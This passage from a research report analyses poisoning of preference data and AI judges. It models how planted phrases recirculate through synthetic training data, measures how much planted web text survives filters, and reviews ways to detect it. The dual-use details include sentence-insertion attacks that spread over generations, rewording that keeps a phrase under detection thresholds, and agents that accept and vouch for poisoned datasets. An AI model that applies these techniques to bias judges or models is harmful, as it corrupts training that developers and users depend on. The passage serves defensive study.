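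Hu and colleagues' documents taught a narrow rule linking one kind of file path to one command, whereas those in *Shallow Beliefs* taught a general attitude. If this is why the outcomes differed, an attacker would have a better chance of planting a specific grading rule than of making a judge careless in general. Researchers could test this by training an open model on documents that describe an invented grading convention, giving it clean post-training, and then having it grade pairs of answers in which only one follows the convention.

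### When planted text comes around again

Models write much of the text that later models learn from. A marker that one model learns can therefore appear in its answers, enter the next model's training data, and reach more models than the attacker targeted. Whether it spreads or fades depends on how much of it survives each round of training.

Let f be the share of training documents that contain the marker. Suppose planted pages stay online and supply a share f₀ of every new model's training text, and that recirculated text adds R times the previous share:

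f(next) = f₀ + R f

The share starts at f₀, then becomes f₀(1 + R), then f₀(1 + R + R²), and so on. If R is below 1, each addition is smaller than the one before, and the share settles at f₀/(1 − R). If R is 1 or more, the share keeps growing until the formula no longer applies, since no share can exceed 100%. If the attacker's pages disappear after the first round, each later round multiplies the share by R.

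R is the product of three quantities:

R = s × a × k

- s is the share of the next model's training text that the previous model wrote.
- a is how often the model writes the marker, divided by the marker's share of the text it learned from.
- k is how much selection by a judge changes the marker's share before the text reaches the next model.

The last of these can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose a model writes two answers to each prompt and the developer trains the next model on the winners. If the marker appears in a small share p of answers, about 2p of the pairs contain it in exactly one answer. If the judge picks the marked answer in 80% of those pairs, the marker's share among the winners is 0.8 × 2p, or 1.6p, so k is 1.6. If the judge ignored the marker, k would be 1, rising to 2 if it always chose the marked answer, which is the maximum for selection between two answers.

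Now suppose that a quarter of the next model's text comes from the previous one, and that the model writes the marker half as often as it read it. Then

R = 0.25 × 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.2

A marker planted in one document out of 100,000 would settle at 1.25 out of 100,000, so recirculation would add only a quarter to what the attacker planted. A larger R adds more, as the table shows.

| R | Share after 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Where it settles |
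|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 f₀ | 1.25 f₀ | 1.25 f₀ | 1.25 f₀ |
| 0.8 | 1.8 f₀ | 3.4 f₀ | 4.5 f₀ | 5 f₀ |
| 1.2 | 2.2 f₀ | 7.4 f₀ | 26 f₀ | It keeps growing |

Growth can be slow even when R is above 1. At one new model a year and an R of 1.2, the marker would take ten years to become 26 times as common.

The quantity a varies most between experiments. In Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, a policy produced a planted trick 0.4 to 1.3 times as often as the trick appeared in the data. With the s and k from the example, R would be between 0.16 and 0.52, and the marker would settle at no more than about twice its planted share.

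Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, measured recirculation more directly. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned, and then had it answer clean questions, as a developer would to produce synthetic training data. With ordinary poisoning attacks, the planted content almost never appeared in the answers. They report a rate below 0.1% in the text, though their tables include figures up to 1.10%. That makes *a* at most 0.55, and usually far less.

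A model repeats a planted claim mainly when somebody asks about its subject. Liang and colleagues checked four samples from large public datasets and found that at most 0.24% of the questions were related to their planted content. Planting more text would not raise that share, because the attacker doesn't choose the questions.

They then designed an attack to get around this. Instead of adding separate poisoned examples, they inserted the planted sentence into ordinary answers on unrelated topics, so a travel itinerary might include a remark praising a company. When they chose the insertion points by analyzing the dataset's common phrases, the sentence appeared in 29% to 88% of the synthetic answers, depending on the target and the version of the attack. That corresponds to an a of roughly 14 to 44, which would put R above 1 even if models wrote only a tenth of the next training set and no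 judge favored the sentence.

Liang and colleagues also repeated the process, fine-tuning each new model on the previous one's synthetic answers. The ordinary attacks lost most of their effect after the first model, but the purpose-built attack kept its effect over five generations and sometimes grew stronger.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a large pipeline. The researchers fine-tuned on a few thousand examples for three passes, and 2% of such a small set is a heavy dose. They also passed their synthetic answers to the next model without having a judge choose between them. An AI judge might well reject an itinerary that breaks off to praise a company, which would make k less than 1.

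As a marker, a stock phrase should recirculate more easily than a false claim because it fits more answers. A false claim about eggs can come back only in answers about eggs, while "As any good cook knows" fits any cooking question and "Happy growing" could end an answer about almost anything. A stock phrase is also less conspicuous than praise for a company in the middle of an itinerary, though it does less harm.

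Selection can also drive the process. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), researchers repeatedly retrained an image generator on a curated selection of its own pictures. With honest curation, the generator drew more and more airplanes, the most preferred class in the dataset. When an attacker corrupted the curation, adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent the damage. In the formula, real data lowers s, but a small reduction will not bring R below 1 if selection strongly favors the attacker's material.

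A judge can learn the bias from recirculated text only if the text links the marker with favorable verdicts; repeating the marker isn't enough. Public preference datasets can supply that link because they publish answers together with the judge's verdicts. If "as any good cook knows" won 80% of its comparisons under one judge, a second judge trained on those verdicts could learn to favor the phrase too, as a reward model does. If the second judge favored it more strongly than the first, k would rise from one round to the next, and a calculation with a fixed R would understate the growth.

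That growth is limited when a judge picks between two answers, because k cannot exceed 2. Runaway growth of the marker is then possible only if s × a is at least one half. Picking the best of four answers raises the limit on k to 4 and lowers the threshold to one quarter, so a developer who reuses the winners of larger contests can tolerate less bias in the judge.

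## Do data filters stop planted text?

Planted text can influence a judge or a policy only if it is still in the data when training starts, and developers discard most of the web text they collect. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. About 3.15 billion of them, or one in 80, contributed to the final pretraining mix. Prompts and answers for preference data go through different, lighter checks, so the obstacles to planted text depend on where the attacker puts it.

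### Filters on web text

Pipelines that start from Common Crawl differ in detail, but *FLUX* (2026), a paper on cleaning web data, describes their core design as largely the same. The table follows Olmo 3's order.

| Stage | What it measures | Effect in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Which parts of a page are real text and which are menus or code | Turned pages into plain text |
| Blocklists and simple rules | Web address, length, share of symbols and letters, repetition, spam phrases | Removed 84.6% of documents, together with the language check |
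| Language | How likely the text is to be English | Counted above |
| Duplicates | Exact copies, near copies, and repeated passages of 500 bytes or more | Removed 75% of what remained |
| Topic and quality | Resemblance to text the developers chose as good | Sorted documents into 24 topics with 20 quality bands each, for the final selection |

The simple rules remove a lot of text because so much of the web is not English prose. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied some of these rules one at a time to a sample of Common Crawl. The English check left 28.2% of the text, a limit on repetition left 45.3%, and a rule requiring at least two uses of common words such as "the" left 50.4%. An ordinary page about storing eggs would normally pass all three.

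A small classifier assigns the quality score. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish a sample of ordinary web text from examples they considered good, including simple explanations and chatbot conversations from WildChat, so the score measures resemblance to those examples. Some developers vary this step by subject. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses separate classifiers for general English, science and code, and none for mathematics.

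Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so random characters score high and ordinary prose scores low. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) reproduced the pipelines behind three web corpora (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM) and one code collection (StarCoder2), and noted that published pipelines leave out perplexity filters. Some developers do use them, and *PLLuM* (2025) describes using one for a family of Polish models.

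Toxicity filters look for offensive content. C4's pipeline can drop any page containing a word on a blocked list, though *From Data to Device* (2026) describes this step as optional. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the list rejected about half the pages generated from 19th-century scientific prose because they discussed sexual selection. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for post-training data, uses a classifier that scores six kinds of toxicity. By default it accepts text whose highest score is below 0.1, rejects text above 0.5, and can send the rest to a language model to review. A polite claim that eggs keep for a month would pass either filter.

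### Checks on prompts and answers

*Themis* (2026), a paper on training reward models for code, gives an unusually full list of checks on preference pairs. The developers first dropped overly long samples and trivial code answers. They then dropped near duplicates and pairs whose prompts were not in English, had a perplexity above 1,200, or overlapped with test sets. The language and perplexity checks applied only to the prompt, so a strange string in an answer would not have triggered them.

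Ettinger and colleagues also removed chosen answers that mentioned other model developers or repeated themselves too much, along with off-topic requests, such as requests for images. WildChat contains so much role-play that one character's name came up 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 chat prompts. For the reinforcement learning stage, they allowed at most ten prompts mentioning any one character. That limit would happen to restrict an attacker who planted many conversations about one invented character, but not one who planted the phrase "as any good cook knows."

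None of these checks measures whether a passage would change a judge's verdict.

### Good form and false content

Zhang and colleagues tested such filters on text containing deliberate errors. Some website owners who object to AI training send crawlers to Poison Fountain, a service that generates fluent but faulty text and code. The researchers collected 2,000 of its responses, and annotators found at least one error in 66.5% of a sample of the code. StarCoder2's filters passed 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files, and 65.2% of the sampled code that passed was defective.

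Results for the service's prose varied more. FineWeb's pipeline kept 13.0% of it, C4's kept 50.8%, and DCLM's kept 0.1%. The low figures are less reassuring than they look, because a single rule requiring most words to contain a letter caused 97.2% of the removals. Most of the prose imitates technical documentation, and FineWeb's pipeline kept only 0.3% of real technical documentation. When the researchers applied DCLM's quality classifier directly, 42.6% of the poisoned prose scored above the threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

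They also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters, and the pass rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. One of the attacks targets preference data, and its poisoned answers sometimes passed more often than the clean ones, which were brief refusals.

A learned quality score can also change when only a document's style changes. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model restyle 100,000 web documents while keeping their information. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the restyled documents passed although the originals had failed. Part of the problem is the training labels, which came from another language model. On a scale of 0 to 5, people rated the educational value of 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than that model did.

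A filter can even increase the share of particular material in the data it keeps. *Gaperon* (2025) hid 35 documents of benchmark questions among 99,965 web documents and ranked them all with four quality classifiers. In general, the classifiers that most improved training efficiency also ranked the benchmark questions highest. Those questions were not meant to cause harm, but a planted document that resembled them would presumably also rank high.

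### Following a comment into the corpus

HalfLife, a method from Graf and colleagues, estimates how much planted text gets through. They applied it to public comment sections, where an outsider can add text to somebody else's page.

| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes blocklists and simple rules | 28.8% |
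| The page passes the English checks | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality threshold | 47.1% |

The last three rates multiply to about 5.5%, and the whole chain gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13% of attempts. Of the roughly 190,000 attempts needed to place 250 documents, only about 6,400 would reach a page with a comment section. The paper's introduction gives the inclusion rate as 0.15%, which would lower the number of attempts to about 167,000 and hardly affects the argument.

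The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the filters score whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends largely on the page around it. Graf and colleagues found that pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. They also had GPT-4.1 reword the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly raise the survival rate.

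Advertisements also put outside text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because most advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but the content was usually in a separate frame that text extraction cannot reach. The little text they could extract was leaked code or suggestions generated by the advertising platform.

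### What the planted claims did to models

Graf and colleagues then trained models from scratch on web text that included claims favoring one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favoring the attacker's brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows results for their largest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters.

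| Planted share of pretraining tokens | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

At the highest dose, the shift was 19.0 points before fine-tuning and 2.6 after. More of it remained in the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, where it fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. In the large model, the dose made no consistent difference after fine-tuning. Each of the three brand pairs had only 20 test questions, so shifts of two or three points could be due to chance.

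The smallest dose, 0.001%, was also far larger than 250 comments. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that dose was about 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 comments of average length. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to place that many.

### How far the 0.13% can be trusted

Some of the assumptions favor the attacker. Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into stored copies of pages, so the estimate leaves out moderators who delete spam, protections against automated posting, and pages the crawler never revisits. In a separate scan, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment sections accepted posts without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would succeed about 0.03% of the time and need roughly 820,000 attempts.

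Duplicate removal made no difference in their test, but their pages came from a single crawl. Ettinger and colleagues pooled 104 crawls and removed three-quarters of their documents as duplicates, so this step could matter more in a real corpus.

The estimate also depends on one pipeline, Olmo 3's. Zhang and colleagues measured how much unfiltered Common Crawl text three other pipelines keep. FineWeb's kept 8.7%, C4's 15.3% and DCLM's 0.2%. Replacing Graf and colleagues' 5.5% with these rates changes the number of attempts needed for 250 documents to about 120,000, 67,000 and 5 million respectively. The comparison is rough and indicates only the size of the uncertainty, because pages with comments may survive more or less often than other pages and each pipeline extracts text differently.

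Text from such a tool has passed every filter in one confirmed case. Nepenthes is a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. Two crawls had captured 36 pages from its maze, and Zhang and colleagues found one of those pages in the released FineWeb corpus, about as many as their copy of the pipeline predicted. FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence. However, Common Crawl had stored such text from only three of the eight sites known to serve it, all three run by the tools' own developers. The maze page was meant to waste a crawler's time, and nobody has shown that it affected a model.

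### Natural wording and effect

Planted text has to look ordinary enough to pass data filters and still sway the judge. *Winter Soldier* (2025) used optimization to construct poisoned pretraining text without trying to make it look natural, and a standard quality classifier rated every piece as low quality.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this step on the four kinds of planted text that Zhang and colleagues had put into pretraining data in 2024 without filtering it. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the rewritten documents, a passage repeated word for word in 1.0%, and claims favoring one product in 65.3%. In the attack meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful content survived 70.0% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%.

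A fixed phrase such as "as any good cook knows" would probably survive rewriting less often, like the trigger, because a rewrite can keep the advice about eggs without the phrase. A statement that fair graders reward answers naming their sources is closer to a product claim and would survive more often. If the data is rewritten, an attacker who wants to bias a future judge through its pretraining would therefore do better to plant ideas than phrases.

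It is less clear whether natural wording weakens the effect on the model. Graf and colleagues wrote their brand claims as labeled chat transcripts, as questions and answers marked Q and A, and as unlabeled plain text. All three worked about equally well before fine-tuning. Afterward, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 2.6 points of the shift from transcripts, 2.2 from the marked questions, and none from plain text, while the smallest model kept the most from plain text. Hu and colleagues' planted command lasted better in prose than in transcripts, even in their larger model, but a preference between brands may behave differently from a command.

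None of this filtering applies to answers written by models in a response pool, because the developer collects those answers directly. Only the checks on preference data apply to them. A perplexity limit would probably catch few of the strings that Li and colleagues used to fool judges, because they searched for text that a model might plausibly write. Fake citations would also pass the limit. A quality filter would help least against honest-label poisoning, because removing bad answers would make the attacker's text a larger share of the data.

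### Filters for manipulation, and defenses for web data

Most filters for manipulation look for instructions hidden in a text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) trains a language model to copy a document while leaving out any commands in it. False alarms are a common problem. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that standard detectors based on a model's internal activity flagged 92% to 98% of harmless passages formatted like an attack. Adding such passages to the training data cut the rate to between 3% and 16%.

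Learned detectors can also be too expensive to run on very large datasets. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) rejected them for this reason when searching more than 1.2 billion web pages for planted instructions. It searched for 3,963 known phrases instead, and the matches were checked by hand. A few hundred thousand preference pairs would be much cheaper to screen. But a filter that looks for planted instructions would miss false evidence that contains no commands, and such evidence did more damage than planted instructions in He and colleagues' attacks on fact-checkers.

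Graf and colleagues suggest three defenses that depend on where text came from:

- Developers could treat comments separately, either by removing them during text extraction or by filtering them on their own. This deals directly with the problem of a short comment passing on the strength of the page around it. It would be harder to apply to forums, where users wrote the whole page.
- They could give less weight to pages that let anybody post without an account. Many harmless pages would lose weight as well.
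- They could compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added user text as riskier. This needs an earlier copy, and most new comments are innocent.

Website operators could also help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, or moderating comments. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comment sections, so a change to its default settings could reach most of them. Zhang and colleagues add that developers could watch the forums where opponents of AI announce their tools, since all three captured sites appeared in such posts. None of these teams tested how much planted text their proposals would stop.

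Developers may also come to rely less on their current filters. Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models, given enough training, performed better when trained on unfiltered web text than on any filtered version they tried. They estimate that this could hold for a pool of 240 trillion tokens once a training run reaches about 10³⁰ operations. Developers would then drop filters that now remove most text, planted or not, and would have to rely more on checking where text came from.

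Chat logs have no surrounding page to check, since a user typed every prompt. If WildChat always gives an IP address the same code, a developer could limit how many prompts come from each address. That would stop one person from planting hundreds of conversations from a single connection, but not someone with access to many addresses.

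## Finding planted manipulation in a finished dataset

Planted text that gets past the filters stays in the finished dataset, along with any labels it has influenced. An investigator who suspects this has the preference pairs and perhaps the policy trained on them, but doesn't know what the marker is or whether one exists. Each pair may look fine by itself, so the investigator has to look for patterns across many pairs.

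### Counting which phrases win

The simplest test takes one phrase at a time, finds the pairs in which only one answer contains it, and counts how often that answer won. A phrase that has nothing to do with winning should be on the winning side about half the time. If it won k of n pairs, its distance from an even split, in standard deviations, is

z = (k − n/2) / (√n/2)

In the earlier example, responses with the cook's phrase won 480 of 600 pairs. Chance alone would give about 300 wins, with a standard deviation of about 12.2, so z is 14.7, far more than chance would produce.

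With 24 wins in 30 pairs, the win rate is still 80%, but z is only 3.3. That would be good evidence against a phrase the investigator already suspected, though an investigator without a suspect has to test every phrase, perhaps a million of them. If each appeared in 30 pairs, more than a thousand harmless phrases would look that lopsided by chance. Keeping the risk of even one false alarm near 5% requires a z of about 5.5.

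| Phrase's true win rate | Pairs needed to reach that threshold |
|---|---|
| 60% | 743 |
| 70% | 186 |
| 80% | 83 |
| 90% | 47 |

At these sizes, the test would catch the phrase only about half the time, because the observed count varies around its expected value. The test would need about 117 pairs to have a 90% chance of catching a phrase with an 80% win rate.

An attacker could stay under the threshold by varying the wording. If ten versions of the cook's phrase each appeared in 60 pairs and won 48, each would have a z of only 4.6. The investigator could combine their counts, but only after recognizing the versions as related. A marker can also be a tone or style with no fixed wording. *SAFER* (2025) analyzes preference data with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which match recognizable ideas. An investigator could count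 wins for each feature the same way.

### A search for goblins

OpenAI has already run a version of this test on its own reward signals, although no attacker was involved. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

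The use of creature words rose more sharply with GPT-5.4. Investigators then compared answers to the same task with and without these words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the answers with creature words higher. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, these mentions increased at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the same pattern.

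The investigators had an easier task than someone looking for an unknown marker, because people had already noticed the words. Testing one suspected phrase requires a z-score of only about 2, which a phrase with an 80% win rate would reach in roughly a dozen pairs. Goblins are also more conspicuous than a phrase like "as any good cook knows", which few users would complain about.

### Why a winning phrase may be innocent

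Good answers tend to share phrases. Careful advice about food often includes "within two hours", and answers with that phrase will win many comparisons because they are better answers. Length has a similar effect because longer answers contain more phrases. If a judge favors long answers, thousands of ordinary phrases may appear in the winning answer in more than half of their pairs, and with enough pairs they will all pass the threshold.

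To help explain why a phrase wins, the investigator can delete it and have the same judge compare the answers again, show the original answers to an unrelated judge, or check which sources the phrase came from. The table shows roughly what to expect for a phrase that won 480 of 600 pairs.

| Why it won | Same judge, phrase deleted | Unrelated judge, phrase kept | Where the phrase came from |
|---|---|---|---|
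| Careful writers use it | Still about 480 wins | About 480 | Many sources |
| The judge overrates it | About 300, or fewer if the answers are worse | Nearer 300, unless it shares the bias | Any number of sources |
| Honest-label poisoning | Still about 480 | About 480 | Possibly only a few |

The investigator should also rejudge some pairs without changing them. If the judge reverses 10% of those, a similar reversal rate after the deletion is only weak evidence that the deleted text influenced the judge.

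An unrelated judge will disagree with the first even on clean pairs, for many ordinary reasons, including different priorities. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback items to test whether a single label reflects one universal idea of quality or one way of resolving conflicts, such as those between helpfulness and safety. Because some disagreement is normal, the useful comparison is between pairs with the phrase and pairs without it. If the judges disagree on 25% of ordinary pairs but on 45% of pairs where the response containing the phrase won, the phrase deserves a closer look.

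If the dataset records who wrote each answer, an investigator can compare each source's win rate with and without a suspicious phrase. Suppose the phrase comes mostly from the strongest model, whose answers win 80% of the time with or without it. The model's quality then explains why the phrase appears in so many winning answers. This comparison fails for a model that adds "Happy growing" to every answer, because there are no answers without the phrase to compare. The investigator learns only that one source supplied nearly all of the phrase's appearances.

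### The scoring error in UltraFeedback

An accidental error has already put wrong labels in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and they went unnoticed. For each answer, UltraFeedback contains four aspect scores, which Cui and colleagues averaged, and a written critique with one overall score. Hugging Face's H4 team used the overall scores to choose the winning answers when it trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a popular open model.

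In 2023 Argilla, a data annotation company, sorted the dataset by the chosen answers' scores and read the ones at the top. Some were bad answers with highly negative critiques but overall scores of 10, the maximum. The company found hundreds of such cases, later narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples, and reported it to UltraFeedback's maintainers and the H4 team.

Argilla then trained its own model, Notus, with Zephyr's recipe but different labels. It averaged the four aspect scores instead of using the overall score, which changed the chosen answer in about half of the pairs. According to the *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the H4 team ran a further experiment to check the new approach.

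| Test | Zephyr, overall scores | Notus, averaged aspect scores |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, conversation (out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| Average of seven academic tests | 52.15 | 52.89 |

Replacing half of the chosen answers barely changed the results, so a developer watching these benchmarks would have had no reason to suspect the labels. The comparison can't show how much harm the error did, because many correct labels were replaced too. TruthfulQA, one of the academic tests, was also unreliable because UltraFeedback includes prompts from it, and Argilla had unknowingly trained on them.

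A developer could search for this kind of error automatically by comparing each score with the judge's written reason for it. This check would miss a judge persuaded by planted text, because its explanation would probably agree with its score. For example, a judge that accepted the Hartwell Institute's finding about eggs would praise the answer for citing evidence.

### Will AI agents notice?

AI agents are a natural choice for reading hundreds of thousands of pairs, but *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, July 2026) suggests that they seldom notice poisoned data unless asked to look for it. The researchers altered public datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, so that the data supported a false conclusion. They added misleading descriptions and placed the altered copies where research agents would find them,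 in private repositories that looked public to the agents. Three agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then researched the subjects in 450 runs. Different authors altered the data and wrote the agents' instructions.

The agents retrieved the poisoned data in 84.2% of runs and flagged a problem in 6.0%, or 27 runs. In 23 of those they blamed an honest mistake, such as a flawed method. Nearly half of all runs ended with the false conclusion and no caveat. Some agents credited the poisoned data with qualities it didn't have. One called it preregistered, meaning the researchers had published their plan beforehand. Others questioned the genuine dataset because of criticism in the poisoned one's description.

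Asking for a more critical analysis did not reliably improve detection. Telling the agents to act as rigorous, skeptical scientists raised detection to 30.7%. Detection reached 77.3% when the agents also had to audit each dataset by looking for papers that used it, checking downloads and other signs of use, running basic statistics, comparing it with related datasets, and considering deliberate manipulation. After the audit, no agent stated the false conclusion without caveats in any run. The best predictors of a high-risk rating were disagreement with other datasets and simple statistical oddities, such as impossible values.

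Preference data has no impossible values, and a planted phrase would not produce a strange average. Comparing datasets carries over better to preference data. If the cook's phrase wins 80% of its pairs in one dataset and 52% in three others, the investigator should find out what is different about the first. Gyevnár and colleagues did not test preference data. Their agents also had to answer a research question as well as audit the data, so an agent that only audits might do better.

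### When the text gives nothing away

Even an informed search sometimes fails. The poison in *Phantom Transfer* consists of short, ordinary answers to general questions, such as one that describes an API as "A software intermediary." To generate the answers, the researchers told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer concisely. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, then had GPT-5.1-mini rate the rest three times and discarded any that showed a hint of favor toward the target.

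Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, but none of the four main filters flagged more than 6% of them, about the same rate as for clean data. One filter was a language model given the target, the method and the model that wrote the data. After that filter removed the examples it flagged, GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining pro-Reagan data still named Reagan as a favorite in 64% of answers, compared with 80% after the researchers removed a random tenth of the examples. Paraphrasing every answer with another model lowered the figure to 60%. For GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing lowered it from 78% to 24%, so the researchers' description of the reductions as marginal doesn't fit that case.

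The filters did catch every example of a known attack that inserts a strange word, and the informed language model removed every example in several other covert datasets. A classifier trained on actual poisoned samples stopped the attack when the target was Stalin, but not for the other three targets.

Questioning the trained model worked better than examining the data. When the researchers asked simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", another model judged that something was wrong in 100% of evaluations of the poisoned models and 30% of evaluations of a clean one. Petri, an automated auditing tool that interrogates a model over many steps, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questions did much worse against a version of the attack in which the model favored Catholicism only when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

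This attack would probably be weaker in a preference dataset. Its success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than the number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, and an outsider who supplied 1% of the pairs would be far below that share. The researchers didn't test whether people reading the answers could find a pattern.

Searching for statistical outliers can flag far more clean pairs than poisoned ones. The best detector that Duan and colleagues tried on their poisoned picture pairs used an image encoder to measure how unusual each chosen picture was. It caught 23.8% of the poisoned pairs at a setting that also flagged 5% of clean ones. If a text detector did equally well on 260,000 pairs, of which 3,900 were poisoned, it would flag about 930 poisoned pairs and 12,800 clean ones. An investigator would then read about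 14 clean pairs for each poisoned one.

Confirming a few poisoned examples makes the rest easier to find. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained a network to place similar images close together, then compared each training image with a small set that experts had verified as clean or poisoned. For the attacks without a trigger on one standard image dataset, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the data. An investigator who had confirmed a few planted answers could search a text dataset for similar ones, but nobody appears to have measured how well this works for preference pairs.

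### Working backward from the model

A dataset can also reveal its effect through what it teaches a model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents a method called SALVE, which looks for an instruction that would have the same effect as training on the data. It has three steps:

1. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust a block of numbers in the place where its standing instructions would go, until the model fits the dataset as well as possible.
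2. Ask the model to repeat its instructions, which turns the numbers into words.
3. Build the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best fit a sample of the data.

Given number sequences written by a teacher model that was biased toward a particular animal, SALVE produced instructions naming that animal in 18 of 20 runs. A related earlier method did so in 7 runs, and seven other methods did so in none. When the researchers mixed in unrelated numbers, SALVE's instructions continued to name the animal as long as the data still changed the trained model's behavior.

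They also tried it on the 25,000 preference pairs described earlier, which were selected to make models sycophantic or misaligned. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three runs recovered instructions that usually let another AI model guess the trait. One set of instructions told the model to "stop being so doubtful" and follow directions. Pairs chosen at random almost always gave generic instructions. But the results were uneven. One run on the sycophancy data recovered only a request for a playful tone, and another included a digression about carbohydrates.

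Those pairs had all been selected to push in one direction. In the 600-pair example, only 1% of the dataset involves the phrase, and a recovered instruction might well describe the other 99%. An investigator could split the data by source, which would concentrate any poison from a single uploader, and run SALVE on each part.

Gradient tracing starts from a bad answer instead of the whole dataset. A gradient is the direction in which training on an example would change the model's weights. If g(z) is the gradient for training example z and g(b) the gradient for a bad answer b, then one small training step of size η on z changes the model's loss on b by about

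−η g(z) · g(b)

A lower loss means the model finds b more likely. Training examples with a large positive product therefore push the model toward the bad answer, even if they look nothing like it. Finding these examples takes a lot of computation, because a full gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, calculated the gradients only for the model's last four blocks of layers and compressed them. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They tested the method on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code, collecting harmful answers from each model and checking whether insecure code scored higher than closely matched secure code. A random insecure example outranked a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only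 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%.

They then removed the 20% of a large fine-tuning collection that most resembled unsafe answers in this sense. This reduced the success of an automated attack on the trained models' safeguards by up to 22% and largely preserved the models' abilities. It also discarded nearly 188,000 examples, most of which no reader would have called harmful.

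Reddy and colleagues worked with ordinary fine-tuning data. The same calculation should be possible with DPO's loss for each preference pair, but the investigator would still need a bad answer to start from, such as output from the policy claiming that eggs keep for a month. If the only change is that the policy uses the phrase "as any good cook knows" more often, searching the dataset for the phrase would be quicker.

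### When every label is right

In honest-label poisoning, each pair can look normal on its own, and deleting the planted phrase or asking another judge probably won't change the verdict. Han and colleagues cite an image experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned examples that had correct labels. A reader would also have little reason to object to a good answer about eggs that contains a stock phrase.

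The association between the phrase and winning remains, and the phrase test can find it if there are enough pairs. But the test can't distinguish an attacker's phrase from a good writer's habit. Records of where the answers came from might, for example if they show that most answers containing the phrase arrived in one week from newly created accounts, but many datasets don't keep such records.

A model may also learn something from the labels that no phrase in the dataset reveals. Magistrali and colleagues, for example, passed on a preference for cats through a judge's choices among number sequences. None of those choices was correct or incorrect, so a second judge's disagreement would not be evidence of manipulation. An investigator could train one copy of a model on the labels and another on the reversed labels, as the researchers did. But comparing the copies would reveal the preference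 only if the investigator thought to ask both about cats.

A developer who knows the phrase can remove its association with winning without deciding whether anyone planted it. Dropping 360 of the 480 pairs that the cook's phrase won would leave 120 wins and 120 losses, and would remove only 0.6% of the 60,000 pairs. Deleting the phrase from all 600 answers would keep every pair, along with the labels' information about the rest of each answer. If the association is with a style or tone, the developer would have to rewrite the answers or collect new ones.

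## How realistic is an outside attack?

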